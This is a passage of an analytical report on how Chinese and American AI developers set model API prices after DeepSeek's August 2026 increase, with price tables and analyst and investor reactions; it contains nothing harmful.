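Those terms can include a share of the proceeds. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot has sought such deals with large American cloud companies and reportedly signed similar ones with smaller platforms. The Chinese company Chinasoft International confirmed one in July without giving details. If a host had to hand over a fifth of its sales, it would need to charge 25% more to keep the same income, making price cuts harder to afford.

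Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) described K3's licence and DeepSeek's new price schedule as two ways Chinese developers were changing their strategies. Moonshot's licence lets it earn money when others sell K3, but may lead some clouds not to offer the model. DeepSeek could set similar terms for a future model, but hosts that already have V4-Pro under the MIT licence can keep selling it at any price.

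## Did Chinese rivals follow, hold or undercut?

No large Chinese developer is known to have raised the price of its main model after DeepSeek did. Zhipu and Xiaomi released better models at their old prices, and in November Xiaomi was still charging the same prices DeepSeek had charged before 17 August. Moonshot and MiniMax released cheaper models in October. Alibaba made the only known increase, on a small model, two months after DeepSeek's.

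### Zhipu kept its flagship price

Zhipu had the easiest opportunity to follow DeepSeek. It unveiled its new flagship, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek published its price list, without announcing a price. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, wrote that Chinese models were moving away from bargain prices, citing Zhipu's several earlier increases as an example. But on 19 August, two days after DeepSeek's new prices took effect, Zhipu opened the GLM-5.3 API at the same prices as the previous model, GLM-5.2, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.3 API即日起正式上线* (2026).

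Those prices are 2 yuan per million tokens of cached input, 8 yuan for uncached input and 28 yuan for output. On the token mix JPMorgan used in June, they average 5.45 yuan, the same as the bank calculated for the older GLM-5.1. The price of Zhipu's flagship therefore seems to have stayed the same since at least early June. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, again at its predecessor's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs like models with two to three trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is that large, and its output cost 100 yuan per million tokens at launch.

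Zhipu did not change its prices, but DeepSeek's increase made Zhipu's models much less expensive by comparison. 吕 relayed an estimate that GLM-5.3 would roughly match V4-Pro's peak prices of 9 and 27 yuan. The estimate leaves out cached input, for which Zhipu charged nearly seven times DeepSeek's peak price. The earlier example job costs 54 yuan on GLM-5.3, which is 5.9 times what it cost on V4-Pro before the increase, 1.4 times the new peak cost and 2.8 times the new off-peak cost.

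Zhipu stayed far more expensive than DeepSeek for an agent that rereads a long history. The example session with 99 million cached tokens costs 234 yuan on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 65.7 yuan on DeepSeek's V4-Pro at peak rates.

Zhipu also had enough cash to wait. It had raised HK$31.4 billion in a share sale on 13 July, according to Morgan Stanley's note of 9 August, and planned to spend more than half on training and computing power. Higher prices would still have helped, because the bank did not expect the company to break even before 2028, but Zhipu had probably made most of its price increases already, in the first months of the year.

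### Zhipu's cheaper model

On 26 August, nine days after DeepSeek's increase took effect, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the flagship's price for input and output, with a temporary discount of half on top. The table compares it with DeepSeek's small models, in yuan per million tokens. It assumes that the discount also covered cached input:

| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Example job |
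|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch offer | 0.115 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 0.23 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 12.9 |

During the offer, the example job cost less than it had on V4-Flash before the increase. At the list price, it cost less than half as much as on V4-Flash at peak. 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) compares the two models and acknowledges that DeepSeek's cached input is cheaper. With 99 million cached tokens, the session therefore costs more at Zhipu's list price (26.4 yuan) than on V4-Flash at peak (21.9 yuan).

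The 97.5% price drop in the same article's headline matches the article's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which costs forty times as much. It is not a cut in any price that Zhipu had charged.

GLM-5.3-Flash was probably not built in response to DeepSeek's increase. Zhipu had already tested it anonymously on OpenRouter and OpenCode as Ox Alpha, and it topped OpenRouter's ranking on its first day. Its design lowers the cost of handling long texts, and Zhipu ran it on 100,000 Chinese chips. But a company can set a price much later than a design, and Zhipu already knew what DeepSeek was charging when it set this one. It could have charged twice as much and still undercut V4-Flash at peak on the example job.

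Two later changes at Zhipu went in opposite directions. On 18 September it introduced GLM-5.3-FlashX, which runs up to five times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash and costs 2.5 times as much, according to 第一财经's *智谱发布GLM-5.3-FlashX 扩算力、提速度、提定价* (2026), so only customers who want the extra speed have to pay more. In October, the price tracker that Calloway uses recorded an 85% cut for GLM-5V-Turbo, an older Zhipu model that handles images. By then Zhipu had a cheap replacement for it, because GLM-5.3-Flash can handle images too.

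### Xiaomi kept DeepSeek's old prices

Xiaomi's decision not to raise its prices in August is the most informative, because it had copied DeepSeek's prices in May. IT之家's *小米发布MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed模式，3倍价格10倍输出体验* (2026) reports that in June MiMo-V2.5-Pro cost 0.025 yuan for cached input, 3 yuan for uncached input and 6 yuan for output. These matched V4-Pro's prices at the time. If Xiaomi's policy had been to match DeepSeek's prices, it would have raised its own in August.

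It left them alone. Xiaomi released the MiMo-V2.6 series on 22 September at the V2.5 prices, and on 18 November Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) still listed these:

| Yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | DeepSeek model with the same prices before 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | V4-Pro |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | V4-Flash |

Customers who could wait for their results paid half as much through Xiaomi's batch service. The smaller model's dollar prices had not changed by 4 December, according to ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

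From 17 August the example job therefore cost 9.2 yuan on Xiaomi's larger model and 38.7 yuan on V4-Pro at peak. DeepSeek narrowed the gap in September with V4.1-Flash, on which the job costs 5.2 yuan off-peak and 10.4 yuan at peak. Xiaomi's larger model falls between those two prices, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, at 3.2 yuan, is cheaper than both.

Xiaomi's models had also improved. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time, while V4.1-Flash scored 39. Off-peak, MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost about 80% more than V4.1-Flash.

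On an earnings call the day after DeepSeek's new prices took effect, Xiaomi's management said that making money from AI was not the priority at this stage, according to 李 in *小米电话会：下半年内存涨势或将趋缓，经营压力转向“可控”，看好澎程放量与AI长期价值*. Management credited competitive pricing, along with the models' abilities and open weights, for a rise in MiMo-V2.5's weekly traffic on OpenRouter from 1.5 trillion to 10.5 trillion tokens in two months. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, did not mention DeepSeek in his prepared remarks.

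By a rough calculation, Xiaomi had little to gain from a price increase. If all those 10.5 trillion tokens had the same mix as the example job and were sold at V2.5's prices, they would bring in about 3 million yuan a week. Xiaomi as a whole took in 108.9 billion yuan in the second quarter, mostly from phones, cars and household devices. Quadrupling the price would have added less to its revenue than a small change in phone sales, and would have put at risk the growth that management was pleased with.

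Xiaomi also publishes its weights under the MIT licence, so other hosts can compete with it. In early December Cohere and DeepInfra sold MiMo-V2.6-Flash at Xiaomi's price, and Featherless charged less than half as much for uncached input. This can only be part of the explanation, since DeepSeek uses the same licence and raised its prices anyway.

Xiaomi did charge more for faster versions of its models. In June, an experimental version of V2.5-Pro that ran about ten times as fast cost three times the normal price. Its V2.6 successor, which Xiaomi says can run up to 20 times as fast, costs ten times the normal price, at 30 yuan for uncached input and 60 yuan for output. Like Zhipu's FlashX, it is optional.

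Some ordinary customers could have seen their bills rise as well. Xiaomi began redirecting requests for the V2.5 models to their V2.6 successors on 14 October and withdrew the old ones a week later, according to IT之家's *小米MiMo-V2.5-Pro模型今日下线，替换为V2.6-Pro后将支持多模态理解* (2026). Customers of the smaller model who had set no limit on answer length moved from a default limit of 32,768 tokens to 131,072. The price per token was the same, but the maximum output charge for a single request under the default limit quadrupled.

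### What investors expected

Investors initially saw DeepSeek's planned price increase as good news for its competitors. On the morning of 7 August, the day after DeepSeek warned of it, MiniMax's shares were up 14% in Hong Kong and Zhipu's 9.75%. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek拟大幅涨价抬升行业底线 MiniMax入通次日大涨14%* (2026) attributed the gains to expectations of higher prices across the industry and to money flowing into the shares.

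The second reason makes the first hard to measure. MiniMax had joined Stock Connect, the scheme that lets mainland Chinese investors buy Hong Kong shares, the day before. Its shares had also fallen by as much as 77% from their 1 June high, so even a small recovery would be a large percentage gain. Zhipu's gain is slightly better evidence because the Stock Connect news did not concern it directly, but one morning's trading is still weak evidence. Any move after 13 August would be even harder to attribute because Zhipu unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

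Analysts agreed that the increase helped the industry but disagreed widely about what MiniMax was worth. Morgan Stanley took the warning as a sign of better pricing discipline and expected each new generation of Chinese models to cost more. It cited a rise in the average output price of eight Chinese developers, from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. This average rises whenever companies add expensive new models, even if nobody raises the price of an existing one. The figures also predate DeepSeek's increase.

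Morgan Stanley raised its target price for Zhipu's shares from HK$990 to HK$1,700 and lowered MiniMax's from HK$1,100 to HK$900. JPMorgan, a week later, raised both:

| | JPMorgan's old target | New target, 16 August | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | HK$1,600 | HK$1,800 | +12.5% | Overweight |
| MiniMax | HK$160 | HK$260 | +62.5% | Neutral |

Even after that increase, JPMorgan's target for MiniMax was less than a third of Morgan Stanley's.

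### JPMorgan's warning about MiniMax

董's *摩根大通：GLM-5.3升级+DeepSeek提价重塑中国AI，上调智谱与MiniMax目标价* summarises a JPMorgan note of 16 August that sorts models by price and ability. A model is in a strong position, on what economists call the Pareto frontier, if no competitor offers more ability for the same money or less, or similar ability for less money. The bank preferred companies at the high-ability end of the frontier, because price changes for weaker models do them little harm and every jump in ability opens up new kinds of work. It expected competition to intensify at the cheap end, where it thought only companies with lower running costs could keep their lead.

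By that standard, DeepSeek was still the industry's cost benchmark after the increase. JPMorgan concluded that the old prices had left considerable room to charge more and that DeepSeek's models were still cheap for what they could do. It attributed this advantage to the models' efficient design, which the price increase did not change.

MiniMax's M3 had no clear advantage in capability or price. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were more capable, and DeepSeek had long been cheaper. DeepSeek's increase somewhat eased competitive pressure on MiniMax where customers could use either company's model, and JPMorgan assumed that MiniMax would keep more customers and could charge somewhat more. But it warned that the relief came from a competitor's decision and could be reversed when prices and models changed.

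JPMorgan's warning that the price increase might not last fits poorly with its forecasts. The bank left its estimate of MiniMax's 2026 revenue unchanged, raised those for 2027 to 2030 by 11% to 21%, and based its target price on the profits it expected in 2030. It therefore counted the benefit of the increase in the most distant years, when that benefit was least certain. Part of the upgrade rested more soundly on H3, MiniMax's new video model, though JPMorgan doubted that MiniMax could earn as much from video as ByteDance and Kuaishou, which have their own audiences and advertisers.

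DeepSeek reversed the relief 25 days after the note, when it released V4.1-Flash. Blended prices on JPMorgan's June mix show the effect, if MiniMax had not changed M3's price in the meantime:

| Yuan per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August | 2.15 | 4.31 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | 0.56 | 1.12 |

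In early August, MiniMax's M3 cost 31% more than V4-Pro. After DeepSeek's increase, M3 was at least a third cheaper for a few weeks. Then DeepSeek began selling a model it ranked above V4-Pro, and M3 cost 29% more than the new model at peak and 2.6 times as much off-peak. This left MiniMax in a worse position on price than before the increase. JPMorgan had not forecast a cut, but it had said that a new price or a new model could end the relief, and both arrived on the same day.

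MiniMax responded in October with M3.1 Flash, priced at 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output. Calloway reports that MiniMax described it as three times as fast as M3 at a third of the cost. Its prices equal V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices for uncached input and output but, unlike V4.1-Flash's, do not double during office hours. The match may be a coincidence, since both prices are round numbers, but MiniMax had just lost its price advantage and had good reason to match DeepSeek.

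JPMorgan had said that MiniMax's next model needed to be either markedly more capable or outstanding value. M3.1 Flash is an attempt at outstanding value. For uncached input and output, it costs half as much as V4.1-Flash at peak times and the same off-peak. Calloway also mentions independent tests that found a high rate of invented facts, which would reduce the model's value for work that someone has to check.

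### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot raised its prices before DeepSeek did. Its Kimi K3, released in July, cost 100 yuan per million output tokens, which 吕 describes as an increase of two to three times over the previous generation. DeepSeek first warned of its own increase on 6 August, so Moonshot cannot have been following it. DeepSeek could have learned from K3 that developers would pay more for a strong Chinese model, but nothing it has published supports this.

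In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro about a third below K3. If the reduction applied equally to output, a million output tokens would cost about 67 yuan, roughly two and a half times V4-Pro's peak price. A model at that price competes mainly with other expensive models, and Moonshot had several reasons to lower it: GLM-5.3's output cost 28 yuan per million tokens, American companies had cut their prices, and K3 had been expensive from the start. DeepSeek's September cut may have contributed, but it is not the most likely reason.

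Xinhua tied K3's restrictive licence to OpenAI's price cut, but Moonshot had published the licence before OpenAI announced the cut.

Alibaba is the only large developer known to have raised the price of one of its own models. In October it raised the output price of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, by 52%. The tracker that Calloway uses recorded 17 price changes that night, including increases of 50% and 150% for two small models from France's Mistral. Alibaba's increase therefore looks more like part of a wider reassessment of what small models cost to run, or even the result of a change in how the tracker collected its data, than a delayed response to DeepSeek.

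Morgan Stanley cited media reports that Alibaba might also ask large users of future open-weight Qwen models for a share of their revenue, much as Moonshot does with K3.

There is no good evidence of how Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu or the Shanghai developer StepFun priced their own models after August. Tencent and Baidu charged DeepSeek's new rates for DeepSeek's models, but that does not show how they priced Hunyuan or Ernie.

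### Which decisions had to do with DeepSeek

The table sorts the known changes between one model and its successor, and in the price of existing models. Where two prices appear, they are for uncached input and output, in yuan per million tokens:

| Outcome | Company and model | Earlier price | Later price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Zhipu, GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 8 and 28 | 8 and 28 | 19 August |
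| Held | Zhipu, GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4 | 8 and 28 | unchanged | 2 December |
| Held | Xiaomi, V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 22 September |
| Held | Xiaomi, V2.5 to V2.6-Flash | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 22 September |
| Cut | Moonshot, K3 to K3.1 Pro | 100 for output | about a third lower | October |
| Cut | MiniMax, M3 to M3.1 Flash | about three times as much | 1 and 4 | October |
| Cut | Zhipu, GLM-5V-Turbo | – | 85% lower | October |
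| Raised | Alibaba, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | – | 52% higher for output | October |

None of these companies is known to have cited DeepSeek's August increase as a reason for its actions, but price levels suggest a connection to DeepSeek's pricing in two cases. Xiaomi still charges what DeepSeek charged in the spring, so it chose to stop matching DeepSeek in August. MiniMax's prices for M3.1 Flash match DeepSeek's September prices. Overall, there was one probable response to DeepSeek's cut and none to its increase.

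No competitor followed DeepSeek's increase, even though V4-Pro seems to have stayed at its August prices into late November. V4-Flash sold at the August prices for only 24 days, which may have been too little time for competitors to follow, since companies usually wait to see whether a rival keeps its customers before raising their own prices. But Zhipu set two prices during those 24 days, holding one and setting the other below DeepSeek's. The Chinese developers were also watching American companies. 吕 noted in mid-August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had just cut prices or released cheaper models, which gave Zhipu and Xiaomi a reason to hold their prices whatever DeepSeek did.

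## Did US providers respond to the increase?

American companies were already cutting prices when DeepSeek announced its increase, and they continued afterwards. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 both came in July, before DeepSeek warned that its prices would rise. From 17 August, DeepSeek's increase made Luna cheaper per task than DeepSeek's models of similar ability during peak hours, without any further action by OpenAI.

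### The July cuts came first

The prices below are per million tokens of uncached input and output:

| Date, 2026 | Company | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5 | $5 and $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% | $2 and $12 |
| 6 August | DeepSeek | Warns of an increase | – |
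| 10 August | Anthropic | Drops a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10 |
| 13 August | DeepSeek | Publishes its new prices | – |
| 13 August | Google | Releases Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 and $3.75 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 and $20 |

OpenAI announced the July cuts in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had been on sale for three weeks, whereas such cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

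Claude Opus 5 (Willison, 2026) costs the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so its release was not strictly a price cut. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* advertises it as close to Claude Fable 5 in ability at half the price. Existing Opus customers got a better model for the same money, and only those who moved down from Fable 5 paid less per token.

Among smaller competitors, Elon Musk's xAI had also cut the prices of some Grok models and Meta had released the low-cost Muse Spark 1.2 by 10 August, according to *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), an AFP report in B360. The chipmaker Nvidia offered free access to its Nemotron 3 Ultra model while V4-Flash still cost 28 cents for output. Sinolytics, a China-focused consultancy, attributes a rise of about 150% in weekly token volume to that offer and a similar one from Tencent.

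On 6 August, the day of DeepSeek's warning, OpenAI also announced unlimited free text chats with Luna. Lv presents this as a more aggressive step after the July cut failed to stop developers from leaving. But the offer was for ChatGPT users and did not change API prices.

### Was Chinese competition the reason?

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency and did not mention Chinese competitors. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, its largest model, had rewritten some of the software under human direction, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, those two gains would lower costs by roughly 30%, far short of the 80% price cut. Other improvements, for which OpenAI gave no figures, may account for more of the cut. Luna's launch price may also have included a wide margin.

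OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept a thinner margin. It argued in *Building abundant intelligence* that cheaper models make more work worth doing, and that the added revenue pays for further research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast quoted in Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) that with enough usage, OpenAI would not need high margins to pay for training.

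Most outside observers thought Chinese competition played a part. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expected open models from China and the United States to push prices down. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* described Opus 5 as a response to pricing pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and from China. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), the American companies were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Rai reported talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which customers would no longer buy costlier or less capable models.

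Caixin described OpenAI's price cuts as a way to squeeze Chinese challengers, but DeepSeek's behaviour doesn't fit that account well. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated on 31 July that V4-Flash still cost about 60% less per task than Luna after OpenAI's cut. A week later, DeepSeek said it would raise its prices, which a company is unlikely to do when a rival's prices are hurting it.

Caixin's interpretation fits other Chinese developers better. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored the same as Luna on Artificial Analysis's index, but it cost at least 40 cents per task, compared with about 5 cents for Luna, according to Willison's description of a chart. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher and cost 86 cents, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. Customers with simple work now had a good reason to choose Luna over either model.

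### Luna became cheaper than DeepSeek at peak

The next table shows list prices, the cost of the earlier example job, and Artificial Analysis's measurements. The cost per task before the increase comes from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The scores and later costs come from another DeepLearning.AI article, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*.

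| | Uncached input | Output | Example job | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.45 | 52 | $0.03 |
| V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.94 | 52 | about $0.055 |
| V4-Flash, peak | $0.44 | $1.32 | $1.89 | 52 | $0.11 |
| V4-Pro preview, before 17 August | $0.435 | $0.87 | $1.34 | 45 | $0.05 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $2.84 | 53 | about $0.125 |
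| V4-Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $5.68 | 53 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $1.58 | 52 | $0.05 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $5.18 | 57 | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $34.50 | – | $0.40 to $3 |

Artificial Analysis uses DeepSeek's peak rates, so the off-peak costs per task are half its figures. The example job's cost on Gemini assumes a 90% discount on cached input, which Artificial Analysis describes as usual in the industry. The Opus 5 figure is a loose range that Willison gave for a group of more capable models.

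Before the increase, V4-Flash was cheaper than Luna and equally capable. From 17 August, a task cost about twice as much on V4-Flash as on Luna during peak hours and about the same off-peak. V4-Pro scored one point higher than Luna but cost five times as much during peak hours.

Part of this advantage comes from Luna's use of fewer tokens. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gave V4-Flash 35 points at 22 cents per task. Luna, at its second-highest reasoning setting, also scored 35, but it cost 9 cents per task and used less than half as many tokens. Even at off-peak prices, V4-Flash would have cost slightly more than Luna. These scores and costs can't be compared with the earlier ones because the index had since been revised.

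On list prices alone, the cheaper model depended on the type of work. These jobs each produce 1 million output tokens:

| Input | V4-Flash, off-peak | V4-Flash, peak | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million uncached, none cached | $2.86 | $5.72 | $3.20 |
| 1 million uncached, 9 million cached | $0.94 | $1.89 | $1.58 |
| 1 million uncached, 99 million cached | $1.57 | $3.15 | $3.38 |

If both models used the same number of tokens, a coding agent that constantly rereads its history would cost slightly less on V4-Flash than on Luna, even at peak hours. A program that reads new documents would cost 44% less on Luna during those hours.

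Luna's advantage mattered less to Americans working office hours, who paid DeepSeek's off-peak price, and to customers willing to buy V4-Flash from a cheaper host.

DeepSeek also regained the lower list price on 10 September. The example job costs $0.78 off-peak and $1.55 at peak on V4.1-Flash, compared with $1.58 on Luna. The new model's peak output price, $1.20, equals Luna's. DeepSeek may have been matching OpenAI, or it may have converted a round price of 8 yuan into dollars.

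### The more expensive American models

V4-Pro's peak list prices were close to those of more capable American models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had lower list prices for both uncached input and output. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, cost almost the same as V4-Pro and scored 57 in the comparison in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Despite its lower list prices, Gemini cost 40 cents per task, 60% more than V4-Pro at peak and more than three times as much as V4-Pro off-peak.

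The price gap between V4-Flash and the most expensive models narrowed but remained large. Opus 5's output price was 89 times V4-Flash's before the increase. Afterward, it was 19 times V4-Flash's peak price and 38 times its off-peak price. The Next Web put GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task at $1.86, which was more than 60 times V4-Flash's cost before the increase and 17 times its peak cost afterward.

### What American companies did next

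Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on 1 September. On 10 August, four days after DeepSeek's warning, it made the lower price permanent, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* noted that the company did not explain the decision. Dropping the planned increase suggests that Anthropic did not see DeepSeek's warning as a chance to charge more.

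Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Thursday that DeepSeek published its price list, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). The model cost half the original price of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google had released three weeks earlier. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* attributes the new model to developer feedback and better algorithms. Google had known for a week that DeepSeek's prices would rise, though not by how much, and it is unlikely to have planned the release in that time.

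OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol is the best candidate for a response. OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged on 30 July, but on 21 August, four days after DeepSeek's increase took effect, it lowered the input price by 20% and the output price by a third. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new price as promotional and available until at least 21 November. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) cites growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

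Sol's new price suggests that Anthropic was the main target of the cut. Sol's output had cost $30 per million tokens, more than the $25 for Anthropic's Opus 5. After the cut, Sol cost a fifth less than Opus 5 for both input and output, but its output still cost five times as much as V4-Pro's at peak. At its lowest reasoning setting, Sol cost 18 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. V4-Pro cost 25 cents at peak, although Sol is less capable at that setting than its top score suggests.

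OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Luna had been cheaper than Kimi K3 since the July cut, so her claim did not depend on DeepSeek's increase.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek was trying to attract OpenAI's customers. When it announced the higher prices, it also introduced support for OpenAI's API request format and a one-click setup for running its models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers could try V4-Pro without giving up their tools, which also made it easier to switch back to OpenAI's models.

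OpenAI continued to make the same level of ability cheaper in the autumn. In November, Artificial Analysis found that the new GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. By then DeepSeek had been selling the cheaper V4.1-Flash for two months, so its August increase probably does not explain the new model's price.

### What American businesses paid

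The expense-management company Ramp tracks what US businesses pay for AI, after accounting for discounts and switches between models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published on 9 September, puts the average at 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. DeepSeek had not yet released V4 in March, so the release did not start the decline.

Much of the decline was recent, however. Roytburg reports that since 1 August the effective price had fallen 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. If those two companies accounted for nearly all the tokens, more than half of the fall since March came in those six weeks. American businesses were therefore paying less for their usual models while DeepSeek was charging its highest prices.

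The fall was partly due to customers choosing cheaper models. The most capable models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, saw their share of tokens drop from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September, though that was still higher than at the start of July. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, heard from businesses that were steering employees towards mid-priced models such as Terra and Sonnet by default. Among the top 1% of firms, AI spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August, to $7,205 a month, though Kharazian cautioned that many engineers take holidays that month.

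Ramp did not think Chinese or open-weight models were behind these trends. It estimates the use of open models from the share of businesses that use a gateway, which was only 3.6% in its data, and some of those businesses were buying closed models. Chinese competition could still have influenced prices. A company may cut its prices to keep customers, and if that works, few of them will switch to a Chinese competitor.

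American providers seem to have had little to gain from pursuing DeepSeek's customers. Relatively few US businesses had moved to Chinese models, and those that had were spending little on them. Even on Vercel's gateway, where DeepSeek was far more popular, Anthropic collected 65% of July's spending, according to Vercel.

The increase gave American companies an opportunity to raise prices or advertise against DeepSeek. In the weeks around it, Anthropic cancelled a price increase, and OpenAI and Google continued the price cuts they had begun in July. Rivalry among the three companies and lower running costs explain these decisions better than DeepSeek's increase does. Chinese competition in general was a further reason. Some of the cuts are temporary, and the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027.

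## Did the increase end the Chinese price war?

DeepSeek's increase did not end the price war. Chinese developers had mostly stopped responding to one another's price cuts by July, and average list prices were already rising in the first half of the year. The cost of completing a given task kept falling after August, except for a few weeks when DeepSeek's direct customers had to pay more or switch.

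Observers had declared the price war over before DeepSeek's August increase. In April 2026, China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* said that two years of price cuts had ended, because Tencent's cloud business had just followed Alibaba's and Baidu's in raising prices for AI computing. About two weeks later, DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75%. The same newsletter's *The Direction, Not the Floor* then quoted the analyst Chon Tang, who called the new price "a direction" rather than a floor, implying that it could fall further. Three days before the August increase took effect, Caixin wrote that it signalled a break from the price war.

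These verdicts conflict partly because "the end of the price war" can mean several things:

- Rivals stop answering one another's cuts in list prices, which is the strictest meaning.
- Average prices stop falling.
- The cost of a given task stops falling, which is what most customers care about.

Whether the price war ended can depend on whether it is measured by list prices or by customers' bills. If a developer keeps its list prices but releases a model that needs half as many tokens for the same work, its customers' bills fall.

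### Average prices rose during the price war

Two series show Chinese prices rising. Morgan Stanley's covers ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The other is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. CAICT normalises prices before averaging them.

| | Earlier average | Later average | Increase |
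|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, output price per million tokens | 12.2 yuan, first quarter of 2025 | 21.9 yuan, second quarter of 2026 | 80% |
| CAICT, normalised price | 6.8 yuan, late 2025 | 13.46 yuan, first half of 2026 | 98% |

The levels are not comparable, since Morgan Stanley counts only output. Both series end before August, so DeepSeek's increase cannot have caused the rise.

By this test, the price war had ended before its most intense period. Morgan Stanley's average for the second quarter of 2026 was 80% higher than in early 2025, even though that quarter included DeepSeek's 75% cut, Xiaomi's cuts of up to 99% and MiniMax's halving of its M3 price.

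A single expensive flagship can raise such an average substantially. Moonshot's output price rose from about 27 yuan to 100 yuan when it launched Kimi K3 in July, after both series end. That alone would add about 9 yuan to an average that counted eight companies equally. Some existing models, including Zhipu's, had also become more expensive. But unless it is weighted by use, an average of list prices gives a flagship with few customers the same weight as a cheap model that processes trillions of tokens.

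*The Price of Progress* (2025) helps explain how both trends can be real. It reports that the cost of running the most advanced models has been rising by 3 to 18 times a year, while the price of any fixed level of ability has been falling. An average that always includes the newest flagships will therefore tend to rise.

### The case that the war ended

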